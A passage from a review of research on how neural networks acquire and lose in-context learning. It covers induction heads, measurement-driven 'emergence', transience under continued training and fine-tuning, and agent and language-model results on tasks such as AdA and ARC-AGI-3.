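How long a network trains before such a change depends partly on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models saved at many points during training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten models of each size trained from different random starting weights.

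One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. Among the smaller models, some learned it early, some late, and some not at all in 143,000 training steps. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it sooner on average.

The researchers then took the first checkpoint that could do a task and the one before it, which could not. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, which recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could apparently already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right parts of the input.

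The same pattern appeared in an artificial task. A small network was trained to read 16 binary digits and produce 16 more, each of which depended on three of the originals. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time it learned which three digits determined one of the outputs. The order in which it learned the outputs varied between runs. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct digits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

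Induction heads have to find the right place in the context, and a longer context has more places to look. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay the formation of these heads, and suggests that burstiness may help by bringing related items closer together. However, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that models whose induction heads form sooner do not consistently end up with a lower loss.

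### Thresholds in the variety of tasks

Raventós, Kirsch, Goddard and their colleagues found thresholds of another kind, in the number or spread of training tasks. Reddy suggests that a network learns to memorise and learns to use the context independently of each other, and that whichever it learns faster removes most of the error, leaving little for the other to reduce. Memorising takes longer when there are more classes. Suppose it takes 20 steps per class, while learning to use the context always takes 10,000 steps. Memorising is then faster with 450 classes (9,000 steps) but slower with 550 (11,000 steps).

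How sharp the switch looks also depends on how much data the network gets for each task. As a simplified illustration, let the log odds that a network adopts the general solution be $n \times g$, where $n$ is the amount of data per task and $g$ is the general solution's net advantage, which is negative when there are few tasks and positive when there are many.

| Data per task ($n$) | Just below the threshold ($g = -0.5$) | At the threshold ($g = 0$) | Just above it ($g = 0.5$) |
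|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% |

More data doesn't move the threshold, but it makes the change there almost sudden instead of gradual. This is consistent with the results of Raventós and colleagues, in which extra data pushed transformers further to one side or the other of their threshold.

The word "threshold" can still give the wrong impression, because their transformer shifted from memorising to the general solution over a 500-fold range in the number of tasks. A developer who added 10% more tasks at a time would have seen steady improvement. All the tasks were linear formulas, so the threshold is not evidence about whether learning improves in several domains together.

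### Jumps created by the measure

Some of the best-known jumps in ability are between small and large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

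Suppose a model succeeds at a 20-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, it succeeds with probability $p^{20}$.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily while success on the whole task rises from almost zero to more than a third. A short test exaggerates the effect. On a 50-question test, a model that succeeds 1% of the time will score zero more often than not and seem to lack the ability.

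Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family. The ability to solve multiplication and addition problems seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when they counted only fully correct answers, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

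The researchers even created an apparent jump on purpose. Transformers that classified Omniglot characters improved gradually with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting every image in a sequence right.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that all jumps are illusions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes their claim that the abilities "evaporate" under other measures and describes their threshold for calling an ability emergent as strict. All-or-nothing scoring can also be the right choice. A program that needs 20 correct lines is useless with 19, so its user sees a sudden improvement when a model gets all 20 right.

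The objection doesn't account for the sudden appearance of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues measured loss, a continuous metric that reflects small improvements, and it still changed abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the probability that Pythia models gave to the correct token, which stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) agrees that continuous measures are needed but still reports discontinuous changes.

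But the objection matters a great deal for claims about many domains. If a model's accuracy per step improves smoothly in every domain, all-or-nothing tests of similar length will show jumps in law, chemistry and programming at about the same time. That would look like a sudden general improvement in learning, even though the underlying improvement was smooth. With tests of different lengths, the jumps would come at different times. A model passes a three-step test half the time once its accuracy per step reaches 0.79, but it needs 0.99 to do the same on a 60-step test.

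### What the record of released models shows

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data from 1 September 2026 show that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The best models of the earlier type had improved by 6 points a year.

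The record contains something like a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) concludes that reasoning models brought a one-off gain and a faster trend. In the later data, the fitted line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about four months of progress at the new rate. The size of the gap is uncertain because the ranges around the two lines overlap. Since OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, no new record has beaten the previous one by more than about 3.2 points.

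This was probably not the kind of jump that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Developers had started using more reinforcement learning in training and more computation for each answer. Progress accelerated on three of the four measures in the April report, but those three draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers had concentrated their efforts. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the pattern looks more like improvement in the areas where training had changed than a better general ability to learn.

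### Whether an average could hide a jump

An average over many benchmarks can hide a narrow jump. If scores on two of 40 tests rose from 10% to 90%, the average would go up by only four points. Something similar may have happened when scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within six months in 2026. A broad jump would be much easier to see, since a gain of just ten points on all 40 tests would raise the average by ten. The all-at-once view predicts a broad jump, so the steady rise of the index counts against a large one so far.

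This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most benchmarks measure what a model can already do rather than how many examples it needs to learn something new. Byrnes distinguishes knowledge from the ability to learn, and a model that suddenly needed half as many examples in every subject might at first score almost the same on a test of existing knowledge. Scores also can't jump on tests that models have nearly mastered. The index covers only released models, so a change in the middle of a training run would appear only as a difference between releases.

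### From one circuit to many domains

Of the results in these experiments, induction heads come closest to fitting the all-at-once view. A single procedure forms during a short part of training and then works on fiction, computer code and random tokens. Gradient descent can evidently find a general method suddenly, without anyone designing it or changing the data. Reddy suggested that simple methods like this may make more complex ones learnable, and that such a cascade might explain sudden new abilities in large models, but did not test the idea.

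But copying is a small part of learning. It helps a model reuse a protein's name from earlier in a text, but not work out what the protein does. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the measured benefit of context stayed at about 0.4 nats after the jump, with no second jump. Their measure could have missed later progress, because predictions early in a text were improving too.

Large models may go through many such transitions without a visible jump in overall performance. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and colleagues that predicting text consists of many separate subtasks, which networks learn one by one. If a model learns each of a thousand abilities suddenly but at different times, its average performance across them rises smoothly. Sudden learning in small models is therefore compatible with steady progress in large ones. It doesn't make a jump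 across domains more likely unless something makes the transitions happen at the same time.

The ability to learn could improve suddenly across many subjects if they all depended on one method that the network had not yet found. Learning about proteins, chess endings and an invented grammar, for example, could all improve as soon as the network found that method. The network that learned its 16 output digits one at a time does not test this idea, because each digit depended on its own set of inputs and there was no shared method to find. A better test would use tasks that look unrelated but share a hidden method, and would check whether a network starts learning all of them faster at the same point in training.

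## Whether the ability survives further training

Experiments with small networks have shown that a network can learn to use its context and then stop doing so with further training, which researchers call transience. Most earlier research assumed that once training had produced an ability to learn from examples, more training would preserve it as long as the loss kept falling. This assumption was consistent with the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, in which the benefit of context stayed at about the same level once induction heads had formed.

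### A hundred times as many steps

Chan and colleagues stopped their experiments with labelled characters after 500,000 training steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran nearly the same set-up for up to 50 million steps. Their standard transformer had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 Omniglot characters. Every sequence was bursty, so the network could solve every training problem either by copying the label from the context or by memorising each character's label.

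Some test sequences used reassigned labels, which the model could learn only from the context. Accuracy on these sequences rose far above the 50% expected from guessing and peaked some time after the point where the earlier experiments had stopped. It then declined until the ability was gone, while accuracy on a test that required memorised labels rose slowly. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline.

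Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade when some training sequences contained no matching example. Copying fails on those sequences, so only memorising can reduce the loss further. That does not explain the longer runs, where in-context learning faded even though copying always gave the right answer.

Singh and colleagues suspect that attention is slightly too imprecise. Softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero. If three of the eight examples match the new image, and their attention scores are higher than the others by $s$, the matching examples receive

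$$\frac{3e^{s}}{3e^{s}+5}$$

of the attention. That is 92% when $s$ is 3 and 99.6% when $s$ is 6, but never all of it. A label stored in the weights doesn't depend on finding a match, so it could eventually give a slightly lower loss. The researchers offered this as a conjecture and left the test for later work.

### What delays the loss

They then varied the network and the data to see what made the ability last longer.

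| Change | Effect on the peak | Effect on the later decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | Little effect |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings of each character (10 to 20) | Higher | Faster |
| Unequal frequencies, as in Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 | Much later | Slow |
| Wider network (more numbers at each position) | Higher | Slower |

The number of characters mattered more than the amount of data. Two networks each trained on 256,000 images, one with 20 drawings of each of 12,800 characters and the other with 160 drawings of each of 1,600. The first network's ability to use the context peaked higher and declined more slowly, perhaps because rarer characters are harder to memorise. When character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 2, the network never learned to use the context.

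The researchers also replaced the images with the lists of numbers that Meta's LLaMA models use to represent tokens. In-context learning again faded whenever it appeared, and sooner than it had with images. But the task was still to match items with labels, so the experiment was only a little closer to ordinary text.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With a suitable penalty, in-context learning no longer declined during the runs, and the network gradually lost what it had memorised instead. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning became transient again and the network memorised nothing.

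The penalty seems to work by limiting memorisation. It helped when the researchers applied it to the feed-forward layers, where earlier studies had located stored knowledge, or to the layers that process the images, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. The penalty therefore has a drawback, since people want language models to remember facts as well as use examples.

The effect of network width is further evidence that memorising and in-context learning compete for capacity inside the network. Wider networks did better on tasks that could be solved only by memorising, but had no consistent advantage on tasks that could be solved only from context. Wider networks probably keep in-context learning longer because memorising interferes with it less.

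### What takes its place

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer, attention-only transformer, which is small enough to analyze part by part. Each sequence showed two labelled characters and then a new drawing of one of them. The dataset contained 12,800 characters.

Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and character Y had 25. The researchers swapped the two labels in the context and then showed another X. A network that copies from the context answers 25, and one that relies on its weights answers 24. Early in training the network followed the context, but by the end it gave the old label almost every time.

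The network's final strategy combined memorisation with use of the context. Its weights determined which label belonged to the character, but the context had to supply the label itself. The network could recall that character X goes with label 24 only if 24 appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong character. When the correct label did appear, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When neither label in the context was correct, it did barely better than chance.

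In-context learning relied on induction heads, which need the first layer to add information about each image to the label that follows it. The hybrid used the same second layer, but its first layer attended to the label itself. The researchers believe this first layer then added a typical picture of the character that usually has that label.

They checked this by transplanting layers between different points in the same training run. Earlier versions of the network behaved almost the same when given the final second layer, except for a short period at the start. Freezing the first layer at any point also froze the behaviour. The switch from one strategy to the other must therefore have happened in the first layer.

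Sharing a layer also means that the two strategies help each other. When the researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had completed an ordinary training run. In-context learning thus appeared more easily when it was not the only possible solution. Second layers from a network that had learned only the hybrid also helped if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Later ones were too specialised. Once the hybrid had fully formed, switching the network to ordinary data did not produce in-context learning.

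Singh and colleagues summarise this in a small mathematical model that learns by gradient descent on the loss

$$\big(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert ad\rVert^2.$$

The letters $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are lists of numbers, the starred versions are their target values, and each product multiplies every combination of entries. The first layer is represented by $a$ for in-context learning and by $d$ for the hybrid, while $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer, which both strategies share. Progress on $b$ and $c$ therefore helps both strategies, but the last term penalises the network for keeping $a$ and $d$ at once. In the simulation, $d$ was eight times as long as $a$ and therefore slower to learn, so $a$ was nearly learned before $d$ caught up. Then $a$ shrank back to zero, because of the penalty and because the constant $\mu$ prevents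 in-context learning alone from bringing the loss to zero.

When $\mu = 0$, the faster strategy stays. This suggested that in-context learning would last if the researchers removed whatever made it less accurate than the hybrid. They put an exact copy of the new image among the examples, which made finding a match trivial. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer transformer like the one from 2023, although the ordinary version of that network had not completely lost the ability by the end of the run either.

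The result supports the earlier conjecture about imprecise matching and agrees with Bratulić and colleagues' finding about exact copies. It also suggests that text, which is full of such copies, may sustain the ability better than images do.

### Why the general solution comes first

The two-layer experiments explain one case in detail. Two broader theories address why a network would learn a general solution before a specialised one.

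In the theory of Wurgaft and colleagues, a network favours the simpler, general solution until enough training has shown that the specialised one fits better. In the notation used earlier, the two are equally likely after

$$N^* = \left(\frac{C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

training steps. Adding tasks increases the extra complexity $C$ and reduces the advantage in fit $\Delta L$, so both changes postpone the switch. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 2. Doubling $C$ and halving $\Delta L$ then makes the wait 16 times as long.

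When transformers were trained to predict draws from an urn, the delay before they switched from the general solution to the specialised one grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve. If there are enough tasks that the two solutions make almost the same predictions, the difference in their loss, $\Delta L$, approaches zero and the general solution could last indefinitely. Networks with wider feed-forward layers switched to the specialised solution more readily.

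That theory needs three constants fitted to the networks' behaviour. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the timing from the data alone, for a model simple enough to solve. There are $D$ topics, and each is like a loaded die with $K$ faces, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each document consists of $T$ rolls of one topic's die, and the training data consists of $N$ such documents.

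For a topic that was not in training, the best forecast after $t$ words is

$$P(\text{word next}) = \frac{\text{times it has appeared} + 1}{t + K}.$$

With $K = 2$ this is the formula of the coin learner that had trained on every bias. The specialised solution instead works out which of the $D$ known dice is in use, like the learner that knew only two coins. It needs the probability of every word in every topic, about $DK$ numbers in total. Even a learner that uses its data perfectly has an excess loss of about

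$$\frac{DK}{2NT},$$

so what matters is $NT/(DK)$, the number of training words for each number it has to learn.

The general rule turns $K$ word counts into $K$ probabilities, so a network must estimate about $K^2$ numbers to learn it, however many topics there are. Cagnetta and Christensen calculate that the rule becomes worthwhile after about $K^2/(2TG)$ documents, where $G$ is how much the rule lowers the average loss compared with treating all words as equally likely. The specialised solution takes over at around $DK/T$ documents.

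With 32 words, 512 topics, documents of 128 words and a $G$ of 0.25, the general rule appears after about 16 documents and the specialised solution after about 128. With 4,096 topics, the general rule still appears after about 16 documents but lasts until about 1,024. The period in which the network can learn new topics from context grows in proportion to the number of topics.

One-layer transformers matched these predictions closely with no fitted constants. When plotted against $NT/(DK)$, the results for different vocabularies and numbers of topics fell on nearly the same curve, and performance on new topics got worse as the ratio approached 1. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network will inevitably lose the general solution as the data grows, unless a limit on its size or training prevents this.

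The shift away from the general rule is "inevitable" when the list of topics stays fixed as the data grows. If new topics arrive as fast as new words, $NT/(DK)$ stays the same and the general rule persists. The theory also compares separate networks trained on different amounts of data, so it does not describe how a single network changes during training. Cagnetta and Christensen avoid calling the specialised network's learning memorisation because it has stored the topics, not the individual documents. The specialised network is also the better predictor on familiar topics.

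Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a third explanation, that the general solution is an unfinished version of the specialised one. They applied kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity and cannot form circuits, to the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues. With more data, the method first learned the average of the training tasks, then their spread, and only later the finer details that distinguish one set of tasks from another.

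Training tasks of $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ show why this order produces a general learner. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, the same as the standard bell curve. A learner that has learned only the mean and variance can't rule out $w = 0.5$, so it behaves much like ridge regression. The two distributions differ in the average of $w^4$, which is 1 for these tasks and 3 for the bell curve.

Turnbull and Simon report that removing such higher-order differences, without changing the number of tasks, made transformers switch much later too. For regression, at least, how closely the tasks follow the bell curve seems to matter more than how many there are. Their result also shows that a general solution can appear and then disappear without two circuits competing for room, although the transplanted layers are good evidence of such competition in the labelling task.

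### What happens to language models in pretraining

Evidence from real language models is more limited and depends on the ability tested. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) used saved versions of MultiBERTs, a set of models that learn by filling in missing words. They took sentences of the form "The dog is happy", replaced the noun and the adjective with random lists of numbers, and checked whether the model's activations still distinguished the noun from the adjective. Early in training they did, but by the end accuracy had fallen to chance. Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next token, also lost the ability.

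With real words, the use of context faded more slowly. In "The happy is dog", the activations increasingly reflected each word's usual part of speech rather than its position. This makes sense for a model that has seen "happy" many thousands of times. The random lists are a less natural test, because a model's own words start as random lists but become more orderly in training, so by the end of training the test items were unlike anything the model normally received.

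Weight regularisation did not preserve this ability. Anand and colleagues had more success in small networks by repeatedly resetting what the networks had stored about each word, which forced them to rely on the sentence. When the resets stopped partway through training, the networks relied on memory for common words and on the sentence for rare ones.

Results from tests of learning from examples look more favourable. *ICLEval* (2024) follows three language models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights through pretraining. Their ability to copy exactly appeared very early and then rose and fell several times, while their ability to learn rules from examples rose slowly after the first 200 billion tokens. Neither showed the steady decline seen with Omniglot. Singh and colleagues had suggested that the large number of words and their unequal frequencies might delay the loss of this ability in language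 models. They also warned that the risk of losing it grows as developers train small models on more text.

### What happens in fine-tuning

Further training on a narrower kind of data can damage the ability much faster. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained several English-centred models on Basque text, with or without 20% English mixed in. They tested in-context learning with puzzles that don't depend on any particular language. For example, after "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", the model should pick the largest number in the next list.

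| Model | Before | After Basque only | After Basque and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 43.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.2% | 29.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.9% | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | 41.2% | 42.0% |

The smaller Llama 2 model scored below the 31% or so expected from picking an item from each list at random, so it often failed to answer with even a plausible item. Yet it predicted Basque text nearly as well as the version also trained on English. Llama 3.1 was already much better at Basque before the experiment, which may be why the new data affected it so little. Adding English protected Llama 2 less well with Arabic and Indonesian.

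Unlike in the Omniglot networks, accuracy here fell almost to zero within the first few steps and then partly recovered, which suggests that the sudden change of data caused the loss, not a slow takeover by a better solution. Including English in only the first tenth of training gave nearly the same protection in Basque. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that replaying some of the original training data greatly reduces the loss of general abilities, though it doesn't single out in-context learning.

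Fine-tuning a model to answer without examples can stop it from using them. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, prove this for one layer of linear attention that has learned to fit linear functions from examples. If fine-tuning on one function adjusts all the weights, the model's answers without examples are perfect apart from noise. Given examples, it does no better than always answering zero, even on that same function.

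Adjusting only the weights that produce the values does not change how queries match keys. With 16 inputs, the adjusted model removes 90% of the avoidable error on the chosen function without examples. Given unlimited examples, it removes 99.75% on both that function and its exact opposite. Also training the model with examples of the chosen function eliminates the remaining error on that function but quadruples it on the opposite one. Training a model to use examples for one task can therefore slightly weaken its ability to use them for other tasks.

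A model may also retain more than its answers show. In experiments with an artificial grammar, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning soon stops a model from producing sentences that use rules deleted from the grammar. The model can still use those rules to predict the rest of a text that follows them, and loses this ability only after much longer fine-tuning.

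### What transience means for the three views

Gwern argued that a general procedure takes less capacity to store than many separate answers. The transience experiments support this for the early part of training, but a network with enough capacity and enough data for each task may later adopt the specialised solution because it predicts slightly better. The argument for broad training therefore depends on the variety of tasks growing with the amount of training. Internet text may well meet this condition, since more text brings more subjects, but repeating a fixed collection many times would not.

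Training on a fixed list of tasks ended in a solution that suited only those tasks, which gives the acquired-skill view some support. But the general solution worked on new tasks for millions of steps before it faded, which memorized answers could not have done. In the Omniglot networks, the general solution faded even though every training sequence still used it, so disuse can't explain the loss.

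Soares compared good thinking to an attractor well, but these small networks lost the general solution as training continued. This is only weak evidence against his view, because he has in mind systems that face hard and varied problems, where no finite list of answers might be good enough. Still, a system that finds a general method may later lose it, and the training loss will not show when this happens.

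## How efficiently large models and agents learn unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can control exactly what training contains when they use small networks. They can't do this with larger systems, but those systems show how quickly a trained learner can pick up a new task in practice. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an early example, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA). Like RL², AdA learns in its activations, but it uses a transformer as its memory and trains in simulated three-dimensional worlds.

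### An agent that adapts within minutes

A computer generates AdA's tasks, each with a landscape, some objects, a goal, and rules about what happens when certain objects come together. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube get close to each other, a purple cube might replace them. The computer can hide some or all of these rules, and AdA then has to find them by experiment. More than $10^{40}$ tasks are possible.

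An attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA's memory doesn't, so it can use what it learned. In training, it had between one and six attempts at each task. DeepMind's researchers then froze its weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On more than 80% of them, AdA did better on its final attempt when it was given more attempts. It was still improving at 13 attempts, more than it had in training. Learning to use repeated attempts didn't weaken AdA's first attempt, which was as good as that of an agent trained on single attempts.

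The researchers also designed 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with human players. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. When AdA had only one or two attempts, it tried different pairs. With more attempts, it went straight to the right objects and took a shorter route. Across the 30 tasks, AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as people's over the first few attempts. The players complained of lag, though, which may have lowered their scores.

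People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in the generated tasks. The acquired-skill view predicts this kind of failure, although a single task is weak evidence.

AdA matched people only in the number of attempts it needed on a new task. Its outer loop ran for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play even at 30 steps a second.

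### Which tasks AdA practised

Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn much from, so the researchers tried two ways of choosing better ones. The first compared AdA's results on a task with those of a player that does nothing, and kept the task only if the comparison suggested AdA could learn from it. The second kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and replaced them as AdA improved. AdA adapted much better with either method than with random choice, and the archive worked best when AdA had many attempts. The chosen tasks became more complex as training went on, though neither method selected for complexity.

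Clune argued for algorithms that invent new tasks as a learner improves. AdA's curriculum only selects tasks from a fixed pool, but it supports his claim that the choice of tasks matters.

Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks also did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger agents gained more from the bigger pool. The larger pool contained every combination of 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The smaller pool contained every combination of only 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, so many of its tasks had a lot in common. This overlap may explain why 200 million tasks were too few, even though small transformers learned to fit new linear formulas after training on about 32,000.

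This result supports the broad-training view more directly than most evidence from language models, because the researchers changed the range of tasks and kept the agent's size the same. However, the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and defenders of the acquired-skill view would also expect a denser sample of that generator's tasks to help.

Architecture also made a large difference here. A recurrent network without attention failed to adapt in these worlds, but adding attention closed most of the gap with the transformer.

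### A language from one grammar book

AdA learned by acting, whereas a language model can also learn from a textbook in its input. Patel's Gemini 1.5 example used Kalamang, an Indonesian language that hardly appears online. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues had introduced it as a test in 2023, when they gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new ones.

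Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short strings of characters it shared with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

Seth Aycock and colleagues later separated the grammar book's translated example sentences from its explanations, and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. Learning from these examples is still in-context learning, since Kalamang words were new to the models, but it is much closer to matching and copying than to studying the rules of a language and applying them. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may make better use of the explanations.

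### How ARC-AGI-3 counts experience

A translation score measures a model's final performance, but not how much experience it needed. The benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) measures experience by counting actions across 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. A language model that works these out as it plays is doing in-context reinforcement learning, as AdA did, with completed levels as its only reward.

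The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers also wanted every game to be different, so they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than separate solutions to both. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This check is a practical version of Chollet's measure of the distance between tasks, but it only compares the games with one another and doesn't measure how close they are to a model's training data.

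Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. Most people would not get a perfect score, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

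If people typically complete a level in $h$ actions and a model takes $a$, the model's credit for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the extra credit for beating people. Actions spent on exploring count in full, so a player has to work out the game quickly to score well. Thinking between actions is free.

| Model's actions compared with people's | Credit for the level |
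|---|---|
| The same number | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 11% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |

The Foundation stops a model when it has used five times as many actions as people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, in as many actions as people, gets $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$. If it takes twice as many actions, it gets 10%.

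Squaring can make progress look more sudden than it was. If a model goes from taking three times as many actions as people to taking 1.5 times as many, it halves the experience it needs, but its credit quadruples.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The scores below are for the 55 private games that the Foundation uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Provider's own context management |
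|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March–April | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The result for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize had time to test the model at only one level of reasoning effort. The first figure depends slightly on which human baseline is used. According to The Decoder, the original baseline was the second-best of ten players, and the best model at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The Foundation's revised paper uses roughly the median player among those who completed the level.

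Models from before July often failed because they misunderstood the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Opus 4.7 settled confidently on a wrong theory. GPT-5.5, by contrast, had trouble settling on any theory. In one game it correctly suggested that objects were being mirrored, but then considered whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. It seems to have been trying to match the game to one it already knew instead of learning how this one worked.

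Astra did much better at inferring rules from what it saw. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what the controls did and its planned moves. With its provider's context management, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

ARC Prize observed that the best models tend either to miss the point of a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, it had expected models to need far more exploration than people even in games they could solve. A model could score 62.7% by completing every level with 26% more actions than people, but the observation suggests that such a score is more likely to come from playing some levels well and failing others.

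Astra uses experience efficiently, but it cost far more per game than the human testers did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### What the model is allowed to remember

Astra's two scores come from the same model in two different set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model can keep notes it chooses to write, but it loses the private reasoning behind them after every action. The provider's set-up keeps this reasoning and summarises older parts of the game when the record gets too long (compaction).

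OpenAI had already tested the effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company noticed that the model had to work out the game again at each move, because it could see its past actions but not the thinking that led to them. The set-up also deleted the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and added compaction, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text.

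AdA kept its memory until a task was over, but the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up discarded part of the model's memory between moves, so the low scores were partly due to forgetting. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with the same weights, which shows that the earlier test had underestimated the model, not that it had become a better learner.

The choice of set-up also affects how much the models appear to have improved over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two results came from different set-ups. On the standard set-up, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

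Chollet regards some help as fair, and in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* he distinguishes general settings that any customer can use from software built with knowledge of the test. People remember their earlier thoughts while they play, so a set-up that preserves a model's reasoning is arguably closer to the human test. The standard set-up is more useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions.

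Perception may be another obstacle, because the models receive each picture as a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. The Foundation had concluded otherwise, based on the game where hand-built software raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, since the model could evidently read the screen well enough to play. But this was only one game, and the models may find the screens in other games harder to read.

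### Faster learning or practice on similar games

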